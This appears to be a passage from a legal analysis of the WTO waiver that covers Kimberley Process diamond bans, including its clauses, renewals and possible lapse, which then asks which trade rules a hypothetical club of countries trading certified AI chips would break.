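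Leaving the question to panels has also become harder to justify since the Appellate Body stopped working, because a club that relies on the exceptions may never get a final ruling. A waiver takes effect without a ruling but, unlike an interpretation, it expires. The diamond waiver covered governments only until 31 December 2006, and they would need consensus again to extend it.

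## Drafting the waiver and keeping it in force

The General Council's decision of 15 May 2003 (WT/L/518) suspends three GATT obligations in a few paragraphs. Its drafters had to word it carefully because adjudicators read waivers narrowly, as they did in two disputes that Feichtner cites.

In 1990 a GATT panel examined American limits on imports of products containing sugar. The United States relied on a 1955 waiver that let it restrict farm imports. The panel reasoned that panels should interpret a waiver's terms narrowly because a waiver sets aside basic rules in exceptional circumstances. The United States still won because its limits fell within the waiver's terms.

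The EC lost on this point in the banana dispute in 1997. It had promised trade preferences to African, Caribbean and Pacific countries under the Lomé Convention, and it had a waiver from Article I:1, the most-favoured-nation rule, to grant them. It argued that the same waiver excused the way it shared out its banana quotas, which breached Article XIII. The panel agreed, but the Appellate Body reversed the finding because the waiver did not mention Article XIII.

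### What the clauses guard against

The governments behind the diamond waiver avoided the EC's mistake. Paragraph 1 of their waiver covers exports and paragraph 2 covers imports. The waiver suspends all three rules that a ban on outsiders breaks, Articles I:1, XI:1 and XIII:1, so a complainant who loses under one of them cannot win under another.

The waiver still leaves a gap for goods in transit, because it does not suspend GATT Article V, which guarantees freedom of transit. The Council of the European Union exempted diamonds that cross the EU on their way to another participant, but not those on their way to a non-participant. If officials in Antwerp stopped a parcel travelling from Country N, the invented WTO member outside the scheme, to a buyer in another outside country, N could complain under Article V.

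The waiver covers only measures "necessary to prohibit the export of rough diamonds to" non-participants, with matching words for imports. The EU therefore has to show only that its customs rules are necessary to carry out the ban, regardless of whether the ban is wise or N's diamonds are clean. The general exceptions in Article XX also use the word "necessary", but there the EU would have to show that the ban itself was necessary to protect morals or lives, which it would have difficulty doing.

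N seems unlikely to succeed if it replies that a narrow reading should bring the stricter test back. If the EU still had to prove that excluding N served peace, the waiver would give it little that Article XX did not, and would not provide the legal certainty members wanted. The word does prevent members from using the waiver to excuse restrictions unrelated to keeping outsiders' rough diamonds out, such as a ban on N's gold or an extra tax on a participant's diamonds.

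Measures must also be consistent with the Kimberley scheme. The Lomé waiver covered preferences "required by" the convention, and in the banana case the Appellate Body examined which of the EC's preferences the convention actually required. A diamond waiver with that wording would have covered nothing, because the scheme uses "should" and strictly requires nothing. The phrase "consistent with" lets a government rely on the scheme even though it is non-binding.

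The consistency condition also guards against some of the discrimination that the chapeau forbids. The scheme calls for a ban on trade with all non-participants, so a government that banned N's diamonds but admitted those of a friendlier outsider would depart from the scheme and could lose the waiver's protection. American law creates this risk. Under the Clean Diamond Trade Act, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, the president may exempt a country from the certification requirement for up to a year at a time if the country is taking effective steps to implement the scheme or if the president finds that the exemption serves the national interest. If a president exempted one outsider for diplomatic reasons but not N, N could argue that the American ban no longer followed the scheme.

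It is less clear which version of the scheme the waiver covers. Participants can amend their text by consensus, and a panel might hesitate to let them enlarge a WTO waiver that way. The United States settled the question for its own law. President Bush wrote in his signing statement of April 2003 that later changes could not bind the president without new legislation (White House), and his order implementing the act excludes any change made after 25 April 2003. The question matters less for the waiver than it might seem. A wider definition of conflict diamonds would not change which countries are outsiders, and a ban on polished stones would fall outside the waiver anyway, because paragraphs 1 and 2 mention only rough diamonds.

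An annex lists the members that requested the waiver. Under paragraph 3, any other member can obtain the same protection by notifying the Council for Trade in Goods, so latecomers do not have to negotiate a new waiver, to which someone might object. A government that later joins the Kimberley Process and bans trade with outsiders is not covered by the waiver until it sends this notification.

The preamble's disclaimer on legality stops a complainant from treating the waiver as an admission that the ban would otherwise be illegal, but it fits awkwardly with the WTO's rules for requesting waivers. Under the *Understanding in Respect of Waivers of Obligations*, a government must give the reasons that "prevent" it from achieving its aims by measures consistent with GATT. The sponsors therefore had to explain why they could not act lawfully without a waiver, even though the preamble left open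 the possibility that they could.

Feichtner notes a related doubt about whether members may waive an obligation without first deciding that someone would breach it. The old GATT clause allowed waivers in exceptional circumstances "not elsewhere provided for", which suggests that a measure covered by an exception does not qualify for a waiver. Article IX:3 of the WTO Agreement omits those words, and Feichtner thinks it has arguably replaced the older clause on this point.

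Backdating the waiver to 1 January 2003 protected governments that had enforced the ban from the scheme's first day. Without the earlier date, N could have asked a panel to find that the bans had been illegal in the months before the waiver was granted, though it could not have collected damages for those months.

Paragraphs 6 and 7 protect countries that the ban hurts. A member that believes the ban "unduly impairs" its GATT benefits can ask for consultations. If these fail, it can go to the General Council, which examines the matter and makes recommendations. The council is unlikely to make a stern recommendation, since it decides by consensus and the government that imposed the ban has a seat on it. Paragraph 7 offers stronger protection because it preserves the right to bring a dispute. Feichtner points out that this right extends to measures that comply fully with the waiver.

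### Three countries test the text

Country N has never joined the Kimberley Process, and the drafters had this situation in mind. If the waiver covers the government N complains about, N loses its claims under all three articles, however good N's controls are. N can still seek compensation through a non-violation complaint. The panel in the sugar case accepted that a waiver does not rule out such a complaint, but it required a detailed justification, which the EC had not supplied. N's complaint would be much weaker if N had joined the WTO after 2003, when the ban and the waiver were already public.

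Expulsions raise the question of who decides that a country is outside the Kimberley Process. In July 2004 the Process removed the Republic of the Congo, a WTO member, after a review mission found that it was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. The country returned in 2007. Until then it was a non-participant in the plain sense of the word, so governments covered by the waiver could refuse its diamonds.

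Suppose the Congo had complained that its expulsion was unfair. Under the scheme's rules, as Feichtner describes them, a Participation Committee assesses whether a country still meets the minimum requirements and gives the chair written reasons if it finds that the country does not. The waiver has no test for a fair expulsion, so a panel would have to accept the scheme's decision or review it without a standard from the waiver. It would probably accept a decision made under the scheme's own procedure. If only the EU had struck the Congo from its list, the waiver would not have protected the EU, because the Congo would still have been a participant.

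Suspension is harder to classify than expulsion. The scheme stopped rough-diamond exports from the Central African Republic in 2013, after rebels seized power, but from 2016 it let the country export stones from zones the scheme had approved. In 2024 the Kimberley Process called the end of the embargo a "readmittance", which suggests that the country had been outside. Yet participants had been buying its certified diamonds for years, which makes it hard to call the country a non-participant. If it was still a participant, the waiver did not cover the embargo, and governments would have needed to rely on Article XX. They had a good case under that article because armed groups were profiting from the diamonds.

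The waiver does not protect the ban on Russian diamonds. The EU banned them from 1 January 2024 and, in coordination with the other G7 members, extended the ban that March to Russian stones polished elsewhere. Russia was a Kimberley Process participant at the time and still is. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, says in *Kimberley Process* (2024) that the ban aims to deprive Russia of revenue for its war against Ukraine. The Kimberley definition covers diamonds that finance rebels, so the scheme gives no basis for refusing a participant's certified stones because its government is at war.

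The EU's most obvious defence is the security exception for war and other emergencies. Its case is far stronger for Russian diamonds than it would have been for Sierra Leone's, because the war is on the EU's own border and the diamonds help pay for Russia's side of it. Russia could hardly deny that an emergency exists, since it won the first panel ruling on the exception by citing its conflict with Ukraine. India might be a more awkward complainant, because its cutters lose sales of polished stones mined in Russia.

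A waiver suspends obligations for the measures it describes and leaves every other right, including the security exceptions, unchanged. In a later ruling in the banana dispute, quoted by Feichtner, the Appellate Body explained that a waiver's purpose is "not to modify existing provisions in the agreements, let alone create new law". Russia might argue that the Kimberley waiver defines the only diamond bans that WTO members may impose, but that would misread what a waiver is.

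### The renewals

WTO members have extended the diamond waiver four times. *Waivers 1995* (2016), a WTO Secretariat list, gives the dates of the 2006 and 2012 decisions, and a note in the U.S. Code identifies the 2018 decision. The WTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) records that the General Council adopted the latest extension on 16 December 2024.

| Decision | Adopted | End date | Known changes |
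|---|---|---|---|
| WT/L/518 | 15 May 2003 | 31 December 2006 | Original text, backdated to 1 January 2003 |
| WT/L/676 | 15 December 2006 | 31 December 2012 | Term of six years instead of four; the disclaimer on legality moves from the fourth recital to the fifth |
| WT/L/876 | 11 December 2012 | 31 December 2018 | New dates; title becomes "Extension of Waiver" |
| WT/L/1039 | July 2018 (document dated 30 July) | 31 December 2024 | New dates |
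| WT/L/1213 | 16 December 2024 | 31 December 2030 | New dates; 21 beneficiaries listed |

The operative clauses that Feichtner compares kept the same paragraph numbers in the 2006 decision. The official summaries of the later decisions give new dates and lists of beneficiaries but mention no change in the terms. Members decided on each extension in the last three weeks before the waiver expired, except in 2018, when they finished five months early.

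The Secretariat lists 23 members covered by the 2012 decision, including Switzerland and Panama, and gives the numbers of those two countries' notifications. Switzerland had already notified the WTO in 2003 but evidently had to do so again, so a government cannot assume that it will stay covered when the waiver is extended.

Some governments seem to have let their waiver coverage lapse. Sierra Leone and the United Arab Emirates both sponsored the original request, but neither is on the 2012 list or among the 21 beneficiaries that the WTO lists for 2024. The Emirates chaired the Kimberley Process in 2024 and is one of the world's largest diamond-trading centres. Botswana, a major producer, was covered in 2012 but is not on the 2024 list. These governments may have notified the WTO since then. If they have not, N could bring the same complaint against Dubai that the waiver blocks against Antwerp.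 The 21 beneficiaries make up only about a third of the scheme's 60 participants, counting the EU as one.

The WTO's database of quantitative restrictions gives some idea of who relies on the waiver. The EU cites the waiver there, and so does the United Kingdom, in *Royaume-Uni #6487 (v.4)*, the entry for the British version of the EU regulation, which has applied as domestic law since the end of 2020. A missing citation, as in Canada's entry, proves little. Only 26 members notified any restrictions in 2024, and the WTO Secretariat considers compliance with the duty to notify relatively low. A government's coverage depends on the waiver's annex or its own letter, not on what it writes in the database.

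### The annual review

Article IX:4 of the WTO Agreement requires an annual review of the waiver. Members should ask whether the exceptional circumstances still exist and whether the beneficiaries have met the conditions, and they may then extend, change or end the waiver. For a closed trading club, the review could examine whether the club still deserves the waiver.

There is little sign of such an examination for diamonds. The Secretariat's list has a column for reports, which shows six reports and a correction for the 2009 waiver for American trade preferences for Africa, but none for the diamond waivers. Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) reproduces the agenda for the General Council's December 2024 meeting, at which seven waivers came up for review under Article IX:4. The diamond waiver was not among them, perhaps because members were renewing it at the same meeting.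 The lack of reports doesn't prove that nobody ever reviewed the waiver, but the renewals have evidently been the main occasions on which governments had to act to keep it.

The end date also puts more pressure on the beneficiaries than the review does. Members would in practice need consensus to end the waiver early, so any beneficiary could block that at a review. Continuing the waiver after the end date also requires consensus, which any other member can block.

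In February 2003, IDEX Online described the first end date as a "window" for the industry to reconsider the scheme. It predicted that conflict diamonds would surely no longer be a problem by the end of 2006, but that governments would keep the system because it made the trade more transparent. Governments that kept the ban mainly for better trade statistics would struggle to justify an extension, because a request must state the policy aim and explain why GATT-consistent measures will not achieve it. By the end of 2030, members will have treated the circumstances as exceptional for 28 years.

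### What would happen if the waiver lapsed

If members failed to extend the waiver, the three GATT obligations would apply again from the next day. The EU regulation would stay in force, and officials in Antwerp would go on detaining N's parcels. N could file a complaint, and the EU would have to rely on the exceptions, which the disclaimer in the preamble preserves. A panel usually takes more than a year to report. In that time members could adopt a new waiver and backdate it, as they did in 2003. Even if N won first, the EU could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. A lapse of a few months would be embarrassing but would probably do the EU little harm.

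The United States would have a more serious problem, because section 15 of the Clean Diamond Trade Act makes the act depend on a waiver or a binding Security Council decision, "as certified by the President to the Congress". Without either, American officials would lose the act's authority to refuse uncertified diamonds. Other participants might then have to consider whether the United States still met the scheme's minimum requirements, and a participant that fails them can itself become subject to the ban. Congress meant to keep American law in line with WTO rules, but it also allowed any WTO member to stop the act from applying by blocking a renewal of the waiver.

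The act's history suggests that the consequences might be less severe. President Bush's certification of July 2003 covered the period to the end of 2006. Members renewed the waiver in time, but the next certification came only on 8 October 2009, when President Obama told Congress that a waiver had been in effect continuously since 2003 and would last until the end of 2012 (White House). The act therefore had a waiver but no current certification for more than two and a half years, and the scheme still treated the United States as a participant during that time.

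The note in the U.S. Code records no presidential certification for the years after 2012. It cites the WTO's decisions of 2012 and 2018 instead, and the 2025 printing does not yet mention the extension to 2030. If no president has certified anything since 2009, a dealer whose stones customs officers seized could argue that the act has been out of force since January 2013, even though the waiver has stayed in force. The wording of section 15 would support him, but a court might answer that Congress cared about the waiver and not the certification, or that a president could again certify retroactively.

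The government would have few other powers to use instead. Bush's order of July 2003 also invoked emergency powers, based on an emergency he and his predecessor had declared over diamonds from Sierra Leone and Liberia. He ended that emergency in January 2004, so the American ban now depends mainly on the act.

### Will members renew it in 2030?

Relations among the participants have been bad since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. At the Kimberley plenary in Dubai in November 2024, Russia blocked discussion of the war's effect on the diamond trade, and the EU complained that the scheme had failed to address it for a third year. The *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024) accused Russia of having "again abused the rules around consensus". Because the WTO also decides by consensus, Russia could have blocked the waiver in the same way.

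One month after the Dubai meeting, the General Council still extended the waiver for six years. The beneficiaries include both Russia and Ukraine, along with the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is reassuring, and it is the best evidence there is on whether quarrels inside the scheme endanger the waiver.

Russia had good reasons to let the extension through. Russia also bans trade with countries outside the scheme, so blocking the extension would have exposed its own measures to challenge. Blocking it would also have given Russia no leverage over the G7 ban, which the waiver does not cover. Russia is one of the largest producers of rough diamonds, and the scheme's certificates still help it sell to the countries that will buy from it. These reasons should still apply in 2030 unless Russia leaves the scheme or decides that hurting the United States through section 15 matters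 more.

A government with no stake in diamonds could be a greater threat to the waiver, because it would lose nothing by blocking it to get something else. WTO members do use renewals this way. In December 2025, Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, reported that India had rejected an extension of the ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, and that South Africa and Brazil would accept one only as part of an overall balance. The diamond waiver has so far been too small and uncontroversial to provide much leverage. Its sponsors would help to limit that leverage by requesting the next extension well before December 2030, as they evidently did in 2018, so that a late objection does not leave them with two weeks to bargain.

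Support for the scheme outside the WTO has also weakened a little. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on conflict diamonds unanimously in 2000. It adopted the resolution on the scheme's work in 2024 by an "overwhelming majority", with 37 countries as co-sponsors, according to *Kimberley Process Chair Updates UN General Assembly* from DMCC, the Dubai commodities centre whose head chaired the scheme that year. The governments that sought the first waiver could present the diamond ban as something the whole world wanted. Support is still strong, but a future objector could point to the missing votes.

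The quarrel could do more harm by splitting the Kimberley Process than by blocking renewal of the waiver. The EU has planned its own system for tracing diamonds, in coordination with the G7, to assure buyers that their stones are not Russian. If the EU and its allies left the Kimberley Process and turned that system into a closed trading club, the existing waiver would not apply, because it covers only bans on trade with non-participants in the Kimberley Process. The club's members would have to request a new waiver from the General Council, where Russia would no longer have any reason to let it pass.

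## Finding the trade rules that a certified-chip club would break

AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI systems. No group of countries trades them only among its own members under a common certification. Such a club has only been proposed, mostly in work by researchers who fear what advanced AI could do. A lawyer looking for breaches of trade rules therefore has no customs regulation to examine and must first settle what the club's rules would be.

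### From certified countries to certified chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version of such a club. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than individual firms, for holding their AI companies to agreed safety standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country might have to adopt both restrictions to be certified, so that no member could leave enforcement to the others. The proposal is modelled on civil aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if its government does not meet international safety standards.

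*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that is closer to the Kimberley Process. An international agency would certify how each country regulates the most capable AI systems, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a unique identifier for each chip and a shared register. Members would then add a record of every transfer, random audits, and finally security features in the chips.

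The most detailed text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would keep in declared facilities any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would update its register of these chips at least every 90 days. Article VI sets a presumption that chip sales to other parties will be approved and sales to everyone else denied. Scher and colleagues expect this difference to attract members, much as the threat of losing supply does in the diamond trade. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

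Other proposals would control exports differently. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give each buyer a quota. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a shared list of countries that could get chips only with an international authority's licence. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven include a register of where chips are, but only three control exports of AI chips. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues deals with outsiders who rent chips over the internet, and it mentions banning this only as an option.

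Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal obstacles aside, but Trager and colleagues discuss trade law in a short appendix. They consider import and export controls on AI products and chips "prima facie" compatible with WTO rules, and cite the exceptions for life, health and security as well as the rules on technical standards. They do not first work out which obligations each control would breach. The Kimberley Process governments did this for the diamond ban before they asked for their waiver.

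### How governments restrict chips now

The closest existing equivalent to a chip club is the American licensing system, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the company operated.

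A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in these five countries if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also creates a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

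The same rule also covers rented computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a worldwide licence requirement for chips sent to any data centre that will provide companies from the embargoed countries with more than a set amount of processing capacity. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits the figure to TechCrunch.

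BIS also used the rule to cancel the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The cancelled rule's design was closer to a club. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement that sorted countries into tiers, with 18 in the top one. But the United States alone chose the tiers, whereas a certification club would admit any country that met its conditions.

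American policy towards China has changed direction more than once. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported in January that the Trump administration would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China, with 25% going to the US government. Nvidia had stopped these sales by early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By then, congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills into the annual defence package, but none was yet law.

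One of them, the Chip Security Act, would build part of a certification system. It would have the Commerce Department set up ways to verify where advanced chips are, and would require manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The AI Overwatch Act, in the version a House committee approved in January, would ban exports of the most powerful chips to countries of concern and let Congress block licences for weaker ones. The Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment, which America's allies have also concentrated on. The United States tightened its own equipment controls in October 2023, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

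These governments control exports much more than imports. The closest American measure to an import rule is a BIS warning of May 2025 that using advanced Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, "risks violating" export regulations. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, partly under Articles I:1 and XI:1 of GATT.

### Four rules for a specimen club

Suppose a group of WTO members sets up a chip club, and Country N, which stayed out of the Kimberley Process, also stays out of the club. N has data centres, software companies and one small chip maker. The club's authority certifies a chip after confirming that the chip reports its location accurately, resists tampering and appears in a common register. It accepts applications only from manufacturers in member countries, because it can inspect factories only there.

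Members apply four rules. The export ban and the chip import ban copy the two diamond bans. The cloud ban, an option that Scher and colleagues mention, stops members' companies from renting computing power to customers in non-member countries. The product ban, which comes from Trager and colleagues, keeps out anything that a company designed, made or runs with uncertified computing.

Besides GATT, two WTO agreements matter here. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) governs mandatory product requirements and the tests that go with them. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services such as banking, telecoms and data processing.

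| Club rule | GATT | TBT Agreement | GATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban: no certified chips to outsiders | Articles I:1, XI:1 and XIII:1 | Probably nothing | Possibly Article II:1, if it handicaps outsiders' cloud companies |
| Chip import ban: no uncertified chips from anywhere | Articles I:1, XI:1 and XIII:1; Article III:4 instead of XI:1 if the same rule applies to chips made at home | Articles 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 5.1 | Probably nothing |
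| Cloud ban: no computing power rented to outsiders | Nothing, unless members enforce it through chip licences | Nothing | Possibly Article II:1; Articles XVI and XVII depend on commitments but seldom protect customers |
| Product ban: nothing made or run with uncertified computing | For goods, the same articles as the chip import ban | Unsettled | For services, Article II:1, and Articles XVI and XVII where the member has made commitments |

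The GATT column is mostly the same as for diamonds. A presumption of denial works like a ban, and N can complain of discrimination because members supply one another. Quotas for each buyer would also limit trade among members, so even a member would have a claim under Article XI:1.

A club could not easily avoid breaking WTO rules by charging outsiders instead of banning trade with them. Many WTO members promised in the Information Technology Agreement of 1996 to charge no tariffs on chips and computers. A prohibitive tariff on N's chips would break that promise and therefore GATT Article II, which holds members to their tariff commitments. Members have more freedom to tax exports, because Article XI:1 does not cover charges and few members have accepted limits on export taxes. But a tax that applied only to exports bound for outsiders would still breach the most-favoured-nation rule in Article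 I:1. The 25% that the United States attached to H200 sales to China might breach the same rule if a panel treated it as a charge on exports.

The services entry for the export ban is less obvious. GATS covers any measure "affecting trade in services", and panels have accepted that one measure can affect both goods and services. If N's cloud companies cannot buy certified chips, they will struggle to compete for customers in member countries against companies that can. N could argue that the export ban treats its service companies worse than those of other countries, though it would have to prove the effect on their business.

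### A feature that an engineer can test

The TBT Agreement applies to technical regulations, which it defines as mandatory rules that lay down product characteristics "or their related processes and production methods". A diamond's history is hard to fit into this definition, because it leaves no trace in the stone.

A chip's security features are part of the chip, and an engineer can test whether it responds to a location check, runs only approved software and stops working if someone opens the casing. A law that keeps out chips without these features lays down product characteristics, so N can challenge it under the TBT Agreement as well as under GATT.

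Belfield's unique identifiers would probably count as a product characteristic, because the Appellate Body included means of identification when it interpreted the term in the asbestos case. A certificate would also confirm facts that are more like a diamond's history, such as the record of a chip's owners. That record would probably not count, and neither would a promise about how someone will use the chip. In the seal case, the Appellate Body decided that the EU's rules did not lay down product characteristics, because they depended mainly on who had hunted the seal and why. A panel would look at the chip law as a whole and ask which conditions were essential to it.

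Timing also matters because the technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues, drawing on earlier estimates, think it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a capable state's covert attempt to defeat it. Until then, they want inspectors to keep physical access to the chips. A club that started tomorrow would mostly certify where chips were and who was watching them, and its law would look more like the diamond regulation. As members moved the checks into the hardware, the TBT Agreement would become harder to avoid.

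The agreement would give N four further claims. Article 2.1 requires members to treat imported products no less favourably than like products made at home or in any other country. If N's manufacturer built every required feature into its chips, N would have a strong complaint, because the authority would still refuse to test them. Article 5.1 makes that complaint more specific, since it requires members to give foreign suppliers access to testing and certification on terms no worse than other suppliers get in a comparable situation.

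Article 2.2 forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective. Trager and colleagues point out that national security is one of the objectives it lists, so the dispute would be about whether the club's restrictions are necessary. N might propose that members instead test each chip on arrival, wherever it came from, which would be a much better proposal than the equivalent for diamonds. The club would have to explain what it learns from inspecting a factory that it can't learn from testing the finished chip. It might have a good answer, because a hidden weakness introduced during manufacture can be very hard to find.

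Article 2.4 tells members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. Trager and colleagues suggest that their International AI Organization could supply such standards. Under the tuna ruling on invitation-only membership, that would help only if every WTO member could join the organisation on equal terms. Closed membership would put pressure on N, but it would also weaken the standing of the club's standards.

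The club could remove much of the discrimination in its chip import ban by testing any manufacturer's chips, including N's. Certification would then depend on the chip, not on the manufacturer's government. But someone could still use a secure chip to train a dangerous system in a country with no AI regulation. The club would also lose some of its leverage over that country's government if manufacturers there could qualify without the government's involvement.

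### Renting a chip instead of buying it

A software company in N can rent time on chips in a member country instead of owning them, sending its data and receiving the results over the internet. No goods cross a border, so GATT and the TBT Agreement do not apply to the transaction itself. An export ban alone would leave N with access to as much computing power as it could pay for, so a serious club would also consider a cloud ban.

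American law long made the same distinction. BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice, and notes that BIS had earlier asked Congress for wider authority.

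The most-favoured-nation rule in GATS, Article II:1, covers nearly all services, apart from exemptions that members listed when they joined. Unlike GATT, GATS applies its other main duties only in sectors that a member has chosen to open and listed in its schedule of services commitments. In those sectors, Article XVI forbids limits such as quotas on suppliers, and Article XVII forbids treating foreign suppliers worse than domestic ones, unless the schedule reserves the right to do so. The same law could therefore put one club member in breach but not another.

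Most of these schedules are older than the cloud industry, but they may still cover it. The United Nations classification that many governments used in the 1990s already listed "time-sharing services", which meant buying time on somebody else's computer. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered electronic distribution, because the scope of generic terms can change over time. Trager and colleagues cite this ruling when they assume that trade law applies to AI. A panel would probably read a full commitment on data processing to include renting AI chips, but it would have to check the wording of each schedule.

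Even if every member had made full commitments, N would still struggle to challenge the cloud ban under GATS, because GATS protects the services and service suppliers of other members, and the ban mainly hurts N's customers. A hospital in N that wants to rent chips to analyse scans, for example, isn't supplying a service to anyone in the club. GATT Article XI:1 expressly covers restrictions on exporting goods, but GATS has no equivalent ban on restricting the services a country's own companies sell abroad.

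N's best claim would be on behalf of companies that rent computing power to provide their own services. Suppose one of them sells translation software online to customers in Country P, a club member, and needs P's data centres to run it. A competitor from another club member can rent chips there, but N's company cannot. N could argue under Article II:1 that P treats N's company less favourably than the competitor, even if P has made no commitment. This argument is untested, and it would not help the hospital.

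The club might therefore be able to refuse to rent chips to most customers in N without breaching any trade rule, even though refusing to sell N the same chips breaches three articles of GATT. Much depends on how members write the rule. If P orders data centres on its own territory not to serve outsiders, it regulates a service. The American rule instead requires the hardware exporter to get a licence if the data centre will rent too much capacity to companies from embargoed countries. If data centres cannot get chips because of who their customers are, their government can complain about a restriction on goods, and Article XI:1 applies again.

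### Products made with the wrong computing

The product ban reaches furthest. If a car maker in N designs its brakes with an AI system trained on uncertified chips, P must refuse the car. P couldn't detect this by inspecting the brakes, so it would have to rely on records, as it does for diamonds. GATT clearly covers such a ban. The TBT Agreement also covers it if using uncertified chips is a production method "related" to the car's characteristics, but in the seal case the Appellate Body left open what "related" means.

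When the product is a service, N's position is much stronger than under the cloud ban, because N's companies are now the suppliers. If P blocks a chatbot that N's company runs on uncertified chips, N can rely on Article II:1 and on any commitments P has made. In the online gambling case, the United States had opened the relevant sector without reserving a right to limit remote supply. The Appellate Body treated the US ban on remote betting as a quota of zero, which breached Article XVI. P's block would also breach Article XVI if P had fully opened its market for computer services, as the United States and the EU largely did in the 1990s.

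Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The legal exposure is also hard to limit. Office workers, engineers and designers everywhere may use AI, so a strict product ban could affect almost anything N sells, and P would often be unable to tell which goods it covered. A club that cared about its trade relations would probably limit the ban to AI systems and a short list of products that contain them.

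### More trade at stake than in diamonds

Rough diamonds come from mines in many countries, so the Kimberley Process needed dozens of governments to make its bans effective. By contrast, a few companies dominate the production of advanced chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that three companies, two Korean and one American, make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. Belfield compares this concentration with nuclear technology, where each controlled item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

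The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the EU could enforce most of an export ban by themselves. Counting the EU and each of its 27 states, they hold 31 of the WTO's 166 memberships, so 135 members would start outside the club. China would be the most important of them. Scher and colleagues note that it has an emerging chip supply chain, so it could lose a market for its own chips as well as a supply of foreign ones.

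Much more money is also at stake in chips than in diamonds. By Canada's 2004 figures, producers outside the Kimberley Process mined less than about $17 million worth of diamonds a year. A single data centre at the American cloud rule's limit of 750 H100s would hold more than that in chips, about $23 million worth at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Eastland reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026, even though it had told investors to expect nothing from China. Four such quarters would bring in $9.6 billion, more than the $8.5 billion at which Canada valued the world's rough diamonds.

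Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and that identified Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of them. Most countries are buyers in this market, so the export ban would do them the most damage. The typical outsider in the diamond trade was a small producer that lost its customers, whereas an outsider in the chip trade would lose an input that its banks, laboratories and software companies need. The damage could be far greater than the price of the chips. It would also be harder to prove, because an arbitrator setting the level of retaliation would have to estimate what those companies would have earned with the chips.

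The excluded diamond producers had little money for litigation and little to gain from it. The countries that now need American licences for AI chips include Singapore, a major trading centre, and Brazil, which asked for a WTO panel on American tariffs in the same month that BIS added it to the list of countries needing licences. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, but a club that grew out of the current American lists would exclude China, which has already brought one WTO complaint about chips.

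## Choosing legal cover for a certified-chip club

China's December 2022 WTO complaint about American chip controls (DS615) is the closest thing to a test case for the specimen club. As Jaffe explains in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2026), China claims that the United States breaches Article I:1 by treating exports to China worse than exports to other members, and Article XI:1 by restricting them at all. China also relies on the WTO agreements on services, patents and investment measures, and on GATT Article X, which requires governments to publish trade rules promptly and apply them evenly. It has since amended the complaint three times. In January 2025 it added that American officials were to presume approval for exports to other countries but denial for exports to China. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes the same distinction between its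 parties and everyone else.

The United States agreed in January 2023 to hold consultations, but said that security issues are "political matters not susceptible to review" by the WTO. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending, and Jaffe wrote in 2026 that it had not gone to a panel. China may see little point in winning a panel report that the United States can block with an appeal. China also restricts its own exports on security grounds, so a strict ruling could hurt it too. Both explanations are inferred from the two governments' actions.

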